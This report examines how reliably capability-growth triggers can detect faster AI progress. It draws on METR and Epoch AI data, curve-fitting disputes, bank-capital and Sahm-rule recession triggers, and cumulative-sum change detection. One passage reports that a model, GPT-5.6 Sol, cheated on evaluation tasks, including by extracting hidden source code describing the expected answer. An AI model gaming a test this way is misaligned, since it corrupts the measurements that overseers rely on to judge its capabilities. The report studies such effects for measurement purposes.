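| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 1.23 |

Reading down a column shows the effect of the starting date, and reading across a row shows the effect of the tasks. Together, these effects can make a growth-rate trigger unreliable. Suppose a rule fires when the growth rate since 2024 reaches twice the rate over the whole series. The ratio is 1.8 on the old tasks and 2.2 on the new ones, so the rule would have fired because METR changed its test, with hardly any change in the models it was testing.

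The slope became steeper because the revisions lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It regards the new set as better, and most of the new values fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. Even the new doubling time of 131 days has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, so the fastest growth rate in that range is about one and a half times the slowest.

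METR also could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and partly because the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the software that connects them to the tasks. The first row of the table is the same in both columns largely because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old scores. Any trigger with a fixed baseline is likely to face this problem, because it may be impossible to re-measure models from the baseline years after the test changes.

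Slopes on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on similar choices. Ho and colleagues report a slope of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) using data from 2023 onwards. Including the sparser data from 2019 to 2022 lowers the slope to 0.42 (interval 0.37 to 0.46). The two intervals barely overlap, so neither reliably indicates the slope that a different starting date would give.

Ho and colleagues also re-estimated the slope 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median slope hardly changed, at 0.54, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, a range about as wide as the main interval. If the two sources of error are independent, an interval that accounts for both is roughly 0.40 to 0.70.

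They also looked for deliberate test preparation. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publicity than on other benchmarks. This difference equals two or three months of progress and could easily have arisen by chance.

All these choices affect estimates of the 2024 speed-up, which is probably the most studied so far. The table shows four of these estimates. A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend changes slope.

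| Analysis | Breakpoint | Slope after / slope before |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data since 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, earlier data included | Mid-2024 | About 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, public index since December 2021 | April 2024 | About 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |

The pace on the public index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint on the index. Either something else had already begun to speed up progress, or the fit put the breakpoint too early, which would not be surprising with so few data points. All four analyses show that progress accelerated. A rule with a threshold of 1.5 would have fired on three of them, and a rule with a threshold of 2 on none.

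The choice of models also affects more recent growth-rate estimates. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave a higher growth rate than Anthropic's own figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### Errors that fall on the newest models

Errors that fall mainly on the newest models are the most damaging because they change the slope of the trend line, and these models are also the hardest to test.

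One reason is the shape of the sigmoid. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model that scores about 50% gains one percentage point for every 0.04 units of capability. At 95%, one point corresponds to 0.21 units, and at 98% to 0.51 units, almost a year of progress. At that level, a few errors in the answer key can hide a year's improvement or make it look as if one had occurred. Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem only if some of them are still hard for the best models. However, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet, which could inflate the scores of the models that have.

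METR is also running out of long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

With so few long tasks, the analyst's assumptions do more of the work. METR fits a curve to each model's results, giving the probability of success as

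σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes a mistake in that fit, which it corrected on 3 March. A penalty on large values of β had made all the curves too shallow. This raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

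Lowering only the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, so the effect on the growth rate depends on how many times the horizon has doubled over the window. The rate falls by about a tenth if the horizon has doubled three times, and by about a third if it has doubled once.

The same analysis tested other assumptions on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes:

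- Using only the tasks that METR keeps private cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter.
- Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes cut the horizon to about 9 hours. Better performance gave a worse result, because failures on easy tasks force the curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%.
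- Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. Errors of this kind made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

METR stresses how uncertain the last correction is. Most reasonable alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, but the differences still matter for a trigger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months later. The doubling time between the two was about 97 days if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and about 143 days if it had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The growth rate is a third lower in the second case.

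By June 2026, a new model's estimated time horizon could depend heavily on how evaluators scored cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

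If the starting point is Opus 4.6, at 12 hours about four and a half months earlier, the lowest figure means that progress had stopped. The middle figure implies a doubling time of under two months, and the highest implies one of about a month.

METR called none of the three robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend this way is sensible when judging whether one model is dangerous, but it would be circular in a growth-rate trigger, because the trigger is meant to test whether the trend still holds.

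A model's inference budget, the amount of computation it uses while answering, is less clearly a source of error. Reasoning models perform better when they can think for longer, and the best scores on the index come from settings that use a lot of computation, such as GPT-5's "high". Part of the measured rise may therefore come from using more computation per answer. Epoch AI can't separate this effect from other changes that happened at about the same time, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

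Epoch AI found acceleration on the index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score, but not on its fourth measure, WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Test conditions may explain the difference, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

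### Which curve to fit

So far the trend has been a straight line, perhaps with one bend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a slowdown fits METR's data at least as well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. They estimated that the curve's inflection point, after which the monthly gains start to shrink, was 6 June 2025.

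For a growth-rate trigger the disagreement is severe. If H is the ceiling of such a curve and δ its initial growth rate, the growth rate at a horizon of h is

δ(1 − h/H).

The inflection comes when h is half of H, so growth on this curve had slowed to half its initial rate by June 2025. In METR's straight-line fits to its old tasks, growth since 2024 is 1.8 times the rate over the whole series.

Much of the difference comes from how the two fits weight errors. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, so a 20% error on a model with a three-hour horizon counts about a thousand times as much as one on a model with a five-minute horizon. A handful of recent models therefore determines their curve.

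Their comparison of fits has the same bias. The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential has 340, but only the S-curve was fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they test each curve on the data used to fit it, and that their more elaborate models have more parameters. One of those models is a flexible exponential that includes METR's curve as a special case, yet its error is 2,875. The fitting method evidently affects the error more than the shape of the curve does.

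Later models also count against the simple S-curve. The curve passes close to the data, which were at about 100 minutes in June 2025, so its ceiling is a little over three hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December, before the paper appeared, and even the lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6 is above five hours.

The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's capability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. The basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning in June 2026. Overall growth continues only while breakthroughs produce new technologies to offset the old ones levelling off. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, but by then METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models.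 The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a better test, and on its September 2026 page Epoch AI still describes the index's rise since September 2024 as linear. A linear rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so there is no sign of the plateau so far.

METR has not replied to the paper by name, but it explains on its tracker why it doesn't fit an S-curve. METR sees no sign that growth is slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues would accept much of this. They say that data alone can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve, and that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than replace them.

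Others think growth is faster than exponential. A participant in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accepts that METR's measure probably grows exponentially, but argues that it understates progress because it requires the same success rate on tasks of every length. The participant argues that a horizon measured relative to human performance follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

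Epoch AI fitted eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the three measures that showed acceleration, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. None of the eight shapes levels off at a ceiling, so the exercise didn't test Ge and colleagues' hypothesis.

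A trigger depends on the current growth rate, not the true shape of the growth curve, and a flexible curve estimates that rate poorly. Fitting a parabola instead of a straight line and taking its slope at the latest point makes the variance of the estimate 16 times as large. In the one-year example with six models, this raises the standard error from 2.8 points a year to about 11, which is not much less than the baseline rate. A straight line gives the average rate for the year instead of the current rate, but six models are enough to estimate that average.

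## Allowing for later revision: bank-capital and recession triggers

The estimate of a trend at a given date can change years later, even if nobody corrects the old data, because each new observation alters the fit. Bank regulators have faced this problem since 2010, when they adopted a trigger that depends on the newest point of an estimated trend. The Sahm rule, a simpler trigger for recessions, doesn't fit a trend, but it gave a false alarm in 2024 for another reason. Decades of data exist for both, so economists can check how often the triggers would have been right.

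### How the bank-capital buffer works

A bank's capital is money from its owners that can absorb losses. Regulators want banks to build up extra capital during lending booms, which often end in crises, and to use it if a crisis comes. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), which banking supervisors follow internationally, describes the method. A regulator divides all lending to households and non-financial businesses by GDP, estimates the ratio's long-term trend, and subtracts the trend from the ratio to get the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.

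Two lines turn the gap into a requirement. Below 2 points, banks need no extra capital. At 10 points or more, they need the maximum, 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, with the riskier ones counting for more). Between the lines,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

Britain's figures before the 2007 crisis show the rule at work. The buffers in the last column follow from the formula.

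| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |

Regulators announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, to give banks time to raise the money, while a reduction takes effect at once. The supervisors therefore wanted the gap to cross the lower line at least two to three years before a crisis. In Britain it crossed three years before. But if regulators had ordered the full buffer in the third quarter of 2006 with a year's notice, it would have come into force in the quarter the crisis began.

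The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics. If cₜ is the ratio in quarter t, the filter chooses the trend values μₜ that minimise

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ gives a smoother trend, and an infinite λ gives a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. The buffer calculation sets it to 400,000 because credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

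In 18 of the 24 banking crises in the Basel Committee's table, including all nine that it classes as very severe, the gap averaged more than 2 points in the third year before the crisis. Four of the six crises that the rule missed had spread to the banks from abroad. Germany's gap was about −11 in the year before its 2007 crisis, because its banks' losses had little to do with domestic lending. These figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because the supervisors chose its two thresholds after looking at the same crises.

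### The end-point problem

A trend is least certain at its newest date. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to n evenly spaced observations, each with an independent random error of typical size s. The fitted value has a standard error of about s/√n in the middle of the period, where there are data on both sides, and 2s/√n at the end. The standard error at the end is 3s/√n for a parabola and 4s/√n for a cubic. A one-sided filter uses only end values, so the regulator always works with the least reliable part of the trend.

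Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured how much this matters for the United States. For each quarter from 1980 to 2010, they calculated the gap using only the data up to that quarter, then again using the whole series. From 1995 onwards, they also had archived copies of the original statistics, so they could separate the effect of corrections to old data from the effect of new data. Almost all the revision came from new data changing the estimated trend.

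With the Basel filter, the final gap has a standard deviation of 6.35 points and the revision has one of 4.73, so the typical revision is about three-quarters as large as the gap. The real-time gap was also 2.6 points too high on average, enough to lift a final gap of zero above the lower Basel line.

Edge and Meisenzahl tested alarms by setting a threshold at the 90th percentile of the gaps known at the time. They counted an alarm as confirmed if the final gap for that quarter was also in the top tenth of final gaps.

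| Way of estimating the trend | Size of revision relative to gap | Real-time and final gaps had opposite signs | Alarms later confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.26 | 11% of quarters | 39% |
| Basel filter | 0.74 | 27% | 40% |
| Cubic curve | 1.11 | 39% | 21% |
| Three joined cubic curves | 1.50 | 66% | 3% |

The Basel filter caught 91% of the quarters that ranked in the top tenth in the final data, but the final data did not confirm 60% of its alarms. The more flexible curves did worse because they followed a temporary run-up in credit and had to be revised when it ended. The straight line needed the smallest revisions, but it is not necessarily the right choice, because the long-run path of US credit wanders and fitting a straight line to a wandering series produces false cycles.

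After another year of data, 62% of the Basel filter's alarms still stood, but only 40% did by the end of the data. A regulator who waited a year for confirmation would have used up the banks' notice period and still acted on many alarms that later data overturned.

Several methods of estimating the credit-to-GDP gap gave alarms between 2001 and 2003 that revised data did not confirm. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that a two-point buffer imposed in the last quarter of 2001, just as a recession was ending, could have reduced lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. They concluded that the gap was a poor basis for policy.

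### Which alarms were false?

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, replied in 2014 in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They accept that the end-point problem exists but deny that it makes the gap useless. The buffer is meant to protect banks from crises, so they judge the gap by whether crises follow when it is high.

On that test, a two-sided gap, which uses data from after each quarter as well as before, predicted crises better than the one-sided gap only when the crisis was less than a year away. At the horizons that matter for raising capital, the one-sided gap was much better. A likely reason is that the later years of a boom pull up the two-sided trend in its early years, which shrinks the early gap just when a warning would be useful.

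They also compared six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The gap was the best single indicator for predicting crises two to five years ahead. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did better. The evidence is weaker for emerging economies. The gap was only marginally better than chance there more than three years ahead, though the sample included no more than ten crises.

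Edge and Meisenzahl call an alarm false if the final trend doesn't confirm it, whereas Drehmann and Tsatsaronis call it false if no crisis follows. The American alarm of mid-2003 was false by the first definition but not the second, because a severe banking crisis began 17 quarters later, within the five-year horizon. Both findings can be correct, because the gap can be a poor measure of how far credit is above its eventual trend and still be a good predictor of crises.

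The first test is the relevant one for growth-rate triggers, because it concerns the measurement and not what happens afterwards. AI developers cannot yet use the defence that worked for the credit gap, because it depends on a record of crises that followed high readings, and no comparable record exists for fast AI progress.

The reply concedes other weaknesses. A long boom raises its own trend, so the gap can shrink while the danger remains. The Dutch gap gave warnings from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. In the Basel Committee's earlier table, the Dutch gap averaged 19.5 points in the year before that crisis. The two results probably differ because the later study used a broader measure of credit. A change in how statisticians compile the data can also distort the gap for years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated a one-off jump of 10 points in the ratio, similar to one in Japan's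 series in 1998, and found that its effect on the gap took more than 20 years to disappear. They recommend adjusting the old data for such breaks before using the gap.

They also defend the gap as a guide for regulators, not an automatic rule. The Bank of England looks at it along with 17 other core indicators. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, a more recent study by Drehmann and James Yetman found that the proposed alternatives to the filter have problems too.

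### Scoring an indicator

Central-bank researchers compare indicators by counting two kinds of error: crises with no alarm before them, and alarms in calm periods. The noise-to-signal ratio combines the two:

noise-to-signal = share of calm periods with an alarm / share of crises caught.

Lower is better, and a ratio of 1 means that alarms are no more common before crises than at other times. (Edge and Meisenzahl use the same name for something else, the size of the revisions relative to the gap.) A loss function instead gives each error a weight. If w is the weight on missed crises,

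loss = w × share of crises missed + (1 − w) × share of calm periods with an alarm.

The table applies both of these to three indicators from *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011). The first two columns of figures come from that paper, and the rest follow by arithmetic.

| Alarm line | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal | Calm periods with an alarm | Loss, w = 0.5 | Loss, w = 0.8 |
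|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap above 10 | 67% | 0.16 | 11% | 22 | 29 |
| Property prices 10% above trend | 77% | 0.33 | 25% | 24 | 23 |
| GDP growth above 3.5% | 90% | 0.60 | 54% | 32 | 19 |

The credit gap has the best noise-to-signal ratio and the lowest loss if both errors matter equally. If a missed crisis matters four times as much as a false alarm, the ranking by loss reverses and GDP growth has the lowest, although it gives an alarm in more than half of all calm periods. With that weighting, a permanent alarm would have a loss of 20, which is almost as low as that of GDP growth and lower than that of the credit gap. A low noise-to-signal ratio therefore doesn't show that a trigger suits its purpose, because it can result from a threshold so high that the indicator misses a third of all crises.

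To avoid choosing a weight, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis try every possible alarm threshold and plot the share of crises caught against the share of false alarms. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one that is no better than a coin toss. This is a fair way to choose between indicators, but whoever writes a trigger still has to pick one threshold.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, devised her rule in 2019 as a signal for the US government to start spending to support the economy. If U is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, the rule fires when

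U − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

The rule relies on a historical pattern in which a small rise in unemployment tends to lead to a larger one. It is meant to detect a recession that has already begun, but it is still quicker than the official announcement. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions, sometimes announces one only after it has ended.

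The Sahm rule's record is good but not perfect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that the rule had fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It had also fired shortly before two of them, in December 1959 and October 1969, and once without a recession, in November 1976. The 1976 false alarm conflicts with J.P. Morgan's claim, quoted in Pringle's *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’* (2026), that the rule was "100% accurate" from 1959 until the pandemic.

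The rule fired again with the jobs report of 2 August 2024. Unemployment had reached 4.3% in July, and its three-month average was 4.13%, 0.53 percentage points above that average's low of 3.60% over the previous year. When the figures came out, Sahm disagreed with her own rule on live radio, as she told Marketplace (2024). In the days before, according to Fortune (2024), she had argued that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were magnifying the rise in unemployment. Immigrants looking for work count as unemployed until they find it, so immigration can raise the unemployment rate even if no one has lost a job.

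Other data only partly supported her. The Congressional Research Service noted that employment and GDP were still growing and layoffs had not risen. But almost two-thirds of the past year's increase in unemployment came from people who had lost jobs, mostly through temporary layoffs or because the job had ended, and about a third came from new and returning jobseekers.

The indicator peaked at 0.57 in August 2024 and had fallen to 0.4 about six months after the alarm, according to the investor newsletter DailyWealth. By January 2026 it was at 0.35, according to Pringle. The data vendor DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* notes that the NBER had declared no recession for 2024 or 2025 as of April 2026. The NBER is slow to declare recessions, but 20 months of continued growth make the alarm look false.

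The end-point problem had little to do with this error, because the rule compares unemployment with a recent low, which later data can't change unless statisticians revise the figures. Unemployment really had risen, but the inference from that rise to a recession was wrong. The Congressional Research Service describes the link as a pattern in a small sample, with no theory behind the particular threshold. An AI trigger could give a false warning in the same way if the speed of progress really had doubled, but for a reason that didn't lead to further acceleration.

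The 2024 reading was also very close to the threshold. The official unemployment rate is rounded to one decimal place, so each month's figure can be off by 0.05 points, and rounding alone could move the indicator by up to 0.1. One blogger's calculation from unrounded rates gave 0.49, just under the threshold, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Sahm rule*. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 was about as close to a threshold of 2, but much more uncertain.

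Like other rules with a moving baseline, the Sahm rule can miss a slow, steady change. If unemployment rises by 0.04 points every month, it rises by only 0.48 points in a year and the rule never fires, although unemployment would be 2.4 points higher after five years. In January 2026, Sahm was worried about a slow change of this general kind. She told Pringle that very low hiring was hurting people looking for work without producing the usual pattern of a recession, and she warned policymakers not to rely too heavily on her rule.

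Employ America, a research group, observes that people generally design recession rules to give no false alarms on past data, which inevitably leaves some risk of recession when a rule has not fired. This is another reason why a rule that has not fired is weak evidence of safety. Rules designed this way are useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one.

### Many crises against one acceleration

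Developers could copy Edge and Meisenzahl's method by saving every set of test scores and every fitted trend as it stood on the day, then comparing the growth rate estimated at the time with the rate that later data imply for the same date. After a few years they would know how large revisions typically are. A trigger tested only on today's revised history will look more reliable than it would have been in use. Corrections to old data mattered little for American credit, but METR's change of tasks showed that AI triggers have to allow for them too.

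The scoring methods are much harder to apply to AI, because they need a list of past events. Even nine recessions are too few to pin down a miss rate. If the Sahm rule had a 28% chance of missing each recession, it would still catch nine in a row about 5% of the time, so its perfect record can't rule out a miss rate that high. By the same reasoning, a trigger that caught 24 crises without a miss could have a miss rate of up to 12%. AI has one well-studied acceleration, in 2024, and a trigger that caught it could have a miss rate of up to 95%.

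Treating each AI company as a separate case, as the banking researchers treat countries, would add less evidence than it seems, because companies buy similar chips and adopt each other's methods, so their progress tends to speed up at the same time. The banking cases are not fully independent either, since nine of the 24 crises in the Basel table began between the third quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008.

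Simulation can fill part of the gap. Like Ho and colleagues, an analyst can generate artificial histories with and without a change in the growth rate and count a trigger's errors. These error counts are only as reliable as the assumptions about noise, and they concern only the growth rate. Simulated test scores cannot show how often harm follows an alarm, for which the banking researchers had evidence from their 24 crises.

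## Setting the alarm line: detection delay against false alarms

An analyst who knows the size of the random scatter in the scores can calculate how often a trigger will fire by chance, even without a list of past accelerations. Statisticians worked out how to do this for factories, where a machine that has been making good parts begins, at some unknown moment, to make slightly bad ones. The inspector sees one noisy measurement at a time and wants to stop the machine soon after it goes wrong, but not while it is working properly. E. S. Page published a simple rule for this in 1954, and Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed in what sense such rules come close to the best possible. For a growth-rate trigger, the measurements are the scores of new record-setting models, and the fault is a change in the growth rate.

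### The cumulative-sum rule

Page's rule keeps a running total of evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the calculation. For each new observation x, the analyst works out

evidence = ln(probability of x if the change has happened / probability of x if it has not).

The evidence is positive if x fits the changed state better and negative if it fits the old state better. The analyst adds it to the total, resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when the total reaches an alarm line b:

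new total = max(0, old total + evidence).

Without the reset, years of normal observations would build up a large negative total, and a real change would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could go off.

The simplest case is a jump in level. Suppose a new training method might permanently lift capability 4 points above its usual trend, and scores scatter around the trend by s = 2 points. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a score x points above the old trend gives evidence of (4/2²) × (x − 4/2), or x − 2. In the invented record below, the jump happens just before the fifth release and the alarm line is at 3.

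| Release | Points above the old trend | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | +3.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | +4 | +2 | 3.5 (alarm) |

Neither of the last two releases would have reached the alarm line on its own. The Shewhart chart, an older method, tests each observation separately, and Xie and colleagues point out that this loses the information in earlier observations.

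The height of the line determines the average run length, the average number of observations before the rule fires if nothing has changed. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) prove that a line at b gives an average run length of at least e^b. A line at 3 therefore produces a false alarm no more than once in about 20 releases on average, or once in a little over three years if six record-setting models are released each year.

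The line also determines the detection delay. After a jump of δ points, each release adds δ²/(2s²) to the total on average, which is 2 in this example, so a total of 3 takes about one and a half releases. In general,

delay ≈ ln(run length) × 2s²/δ² observations.

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of releases between false alarms, so going from one false alarm in 20 releases to one in 400 only doubles the delay.

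Lorden measured the worst-case delay, assuming that the observations before the change were the least helpful possible for detecting it. By that measure, no rule can do much better than Page's when false alarms are rare. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak used a less pessimistic measure, the average delay given that the rule had not fired before the change. The formula is the same to a first approximation.

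The approximation is poor when the line is low. Xie and colleagues simulate a mean that rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the change is too small to see on a chart. With the line at 2, the rule detected the change after 60 observations, although the formula predicts a delay of 400. The short delay was partly luck, since this was a single run, and partly due to the formula overstating the delay at low lines. Lowering the line to 1 produced a false alarm at observation 112. Both problems matter for AI, because there is only one history to observe and waiting for a high line to be crossed would take too long.

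### When the slope changes

A faster pace is harder to notice at first than a jump, because the gap between the new path and the old trend starts at zero. But the gap keeps widening. If the pace rises by d points a year, a model released t years later is dt points above the old line on average, and it contributes evidence of (dt)²/(2s²). With m record-setting models a year, the evidence adds up to about

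m d² t³ / (6s²).

It grows with the cube of time, because the evidence per model grows with the square of the gap and the number of models grows as well. The alarm is due when this sum reaches b, the logarithm of the run length in releases, which gives

delay ≈ (6s²b / (md²))^(1/3) years.

The earlier examples used a scatter of 2 points, six models a year, and a pace that doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, so d is 15. With these figures, the delay is about 4.5 months for a run length of 20 releases and about 5.2 months for a run length of 100 releases (nearly 17 years). Cutting false alarms to a fifth therefore lengthens the delay by about three weeks.

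This formula is a heuristic, but it agrees with published theory. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) covers machines, such as aircraft engines, whose sensor readings begin to drift as they gradually wear out. For a single sensor, the expected detection delay is about (6s²b/c²)^(1/3) observations, where c is the drift per observation. Replacing c with d/m and dividing by m to convert observations to years gives the formula above. The paper also proves that no rule with the same run length can do substantially better when false alarms are rare. In its simulations, where 10 of 100 sensors drifted, a ninefold increase in the drift cut the delay from 54 observations to 13, a factor of 4.25. The formula gives 9^(2/3), or 4.33.

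Even the shorter of those delays is 13 observations, whereas in the AI example the alarm is expected after two or three. With so few observations, the delay changes in steps of one release. If models arrive every two months, starting two months after the change, the average evidence is 0.8 after the first release, 3.9 after the second and 10.9 after the third. It crosses a line at 3.0, for a run length of 20, in month four, and a line at 4.6, for a run length of 100, in month six. Depending on when the releases fall, a stricter line may add no delay or the whole wait for another model.

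In general, according to Liang and colleagues, the shortest possible delay is roughly the time the average evidence takes to reach the logarithm of the run length. Raising the run length from 20 to 100 lengthens the delay by 54% for a jump in level but by only 15% for a change of slope. If the gap grows exponentially, as at the start of an epidemic wave, the height of the line affects the delay even less. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applies a slope-change rule to daily case numbers from the first weeks of COVID-19. The rule fired on 26 February, about five days after the estimated change, whether the permitted chance of a false detection within a year was 5% or 1%. The paper also warns that calculations based on the normal distribution may understate false alarms when the sample is that small.

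The usual approach fixes the rate of false alarms and minimises the delay. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) instead fixes the delay and minimises the false alarms. This suits a developer who knows how much warning it needs to prepare its safeguards. Solving the heuristic for the run length gives the following figures for the same example.

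| Required delay | Run length in releases | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 | 5 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 16 months |
| 5 months | 59 | 10 years |
| 6 months | 1,100 | 190 years |

The last row is not credible because it assumes perfectly normal noise and a perfectly known baseline. A faulty benchmark would set off the alarm long before 190 years had passed. But the top of the table does show that, with six models a year and this much scatter, a developer that insists on detecting a doubling within three months will get false alarms about twice a year.

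Better data help more than lowering the alarm line. Reducing the scatter to 1.4 points, about the same as in the real index scores, shortens the delay from 4.5 months to 3.6. Doubling the number of models has almost the same effect.

### What the formula leaves out

The heuristic treats the old trend as known. In practice, an analyst has to fit a line to past models, extend it, and measure how far each new model lies above it, as Cao and colleagues also suggest for data that already have a trend. With a two-year baseline, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 1 point a year, so the extended line is typically off by about 3 points two years after the baseline period ends. That is more than the scatter of a single model. If the line is too low, every new model looks like evidence of acceleration. A fixed baseline is still necessary for the reasons given earlier, but the alarm line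 must include an allowance for the baseline's error that grows with time.

The size of the new slope is also unknown. The analyst can assume a value, such as double the old slope, or find the best-fitting slope for each possible date of change. The second method avoids a guess, but it makes random scatter more likely to look like a change, so the alarm line must be higher to keep the same run length.

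An alarm means that the pace has probably changed, but not necessarily that it has doubled. Any lasting increase, however small, moves capability steadily further from the old trend line and will eventually trigger the rule. If the pace rose from 15 to 20 points a year, a rule with a run length of 20 could fire after about nine months. The rule would have correctly detected a change, but the increase would fall short of the threshold in a policy that specifies a doubling. A developer with such a policy would still need to estimate the new slope, with a margin of error, before deciding whether its commitment applied.

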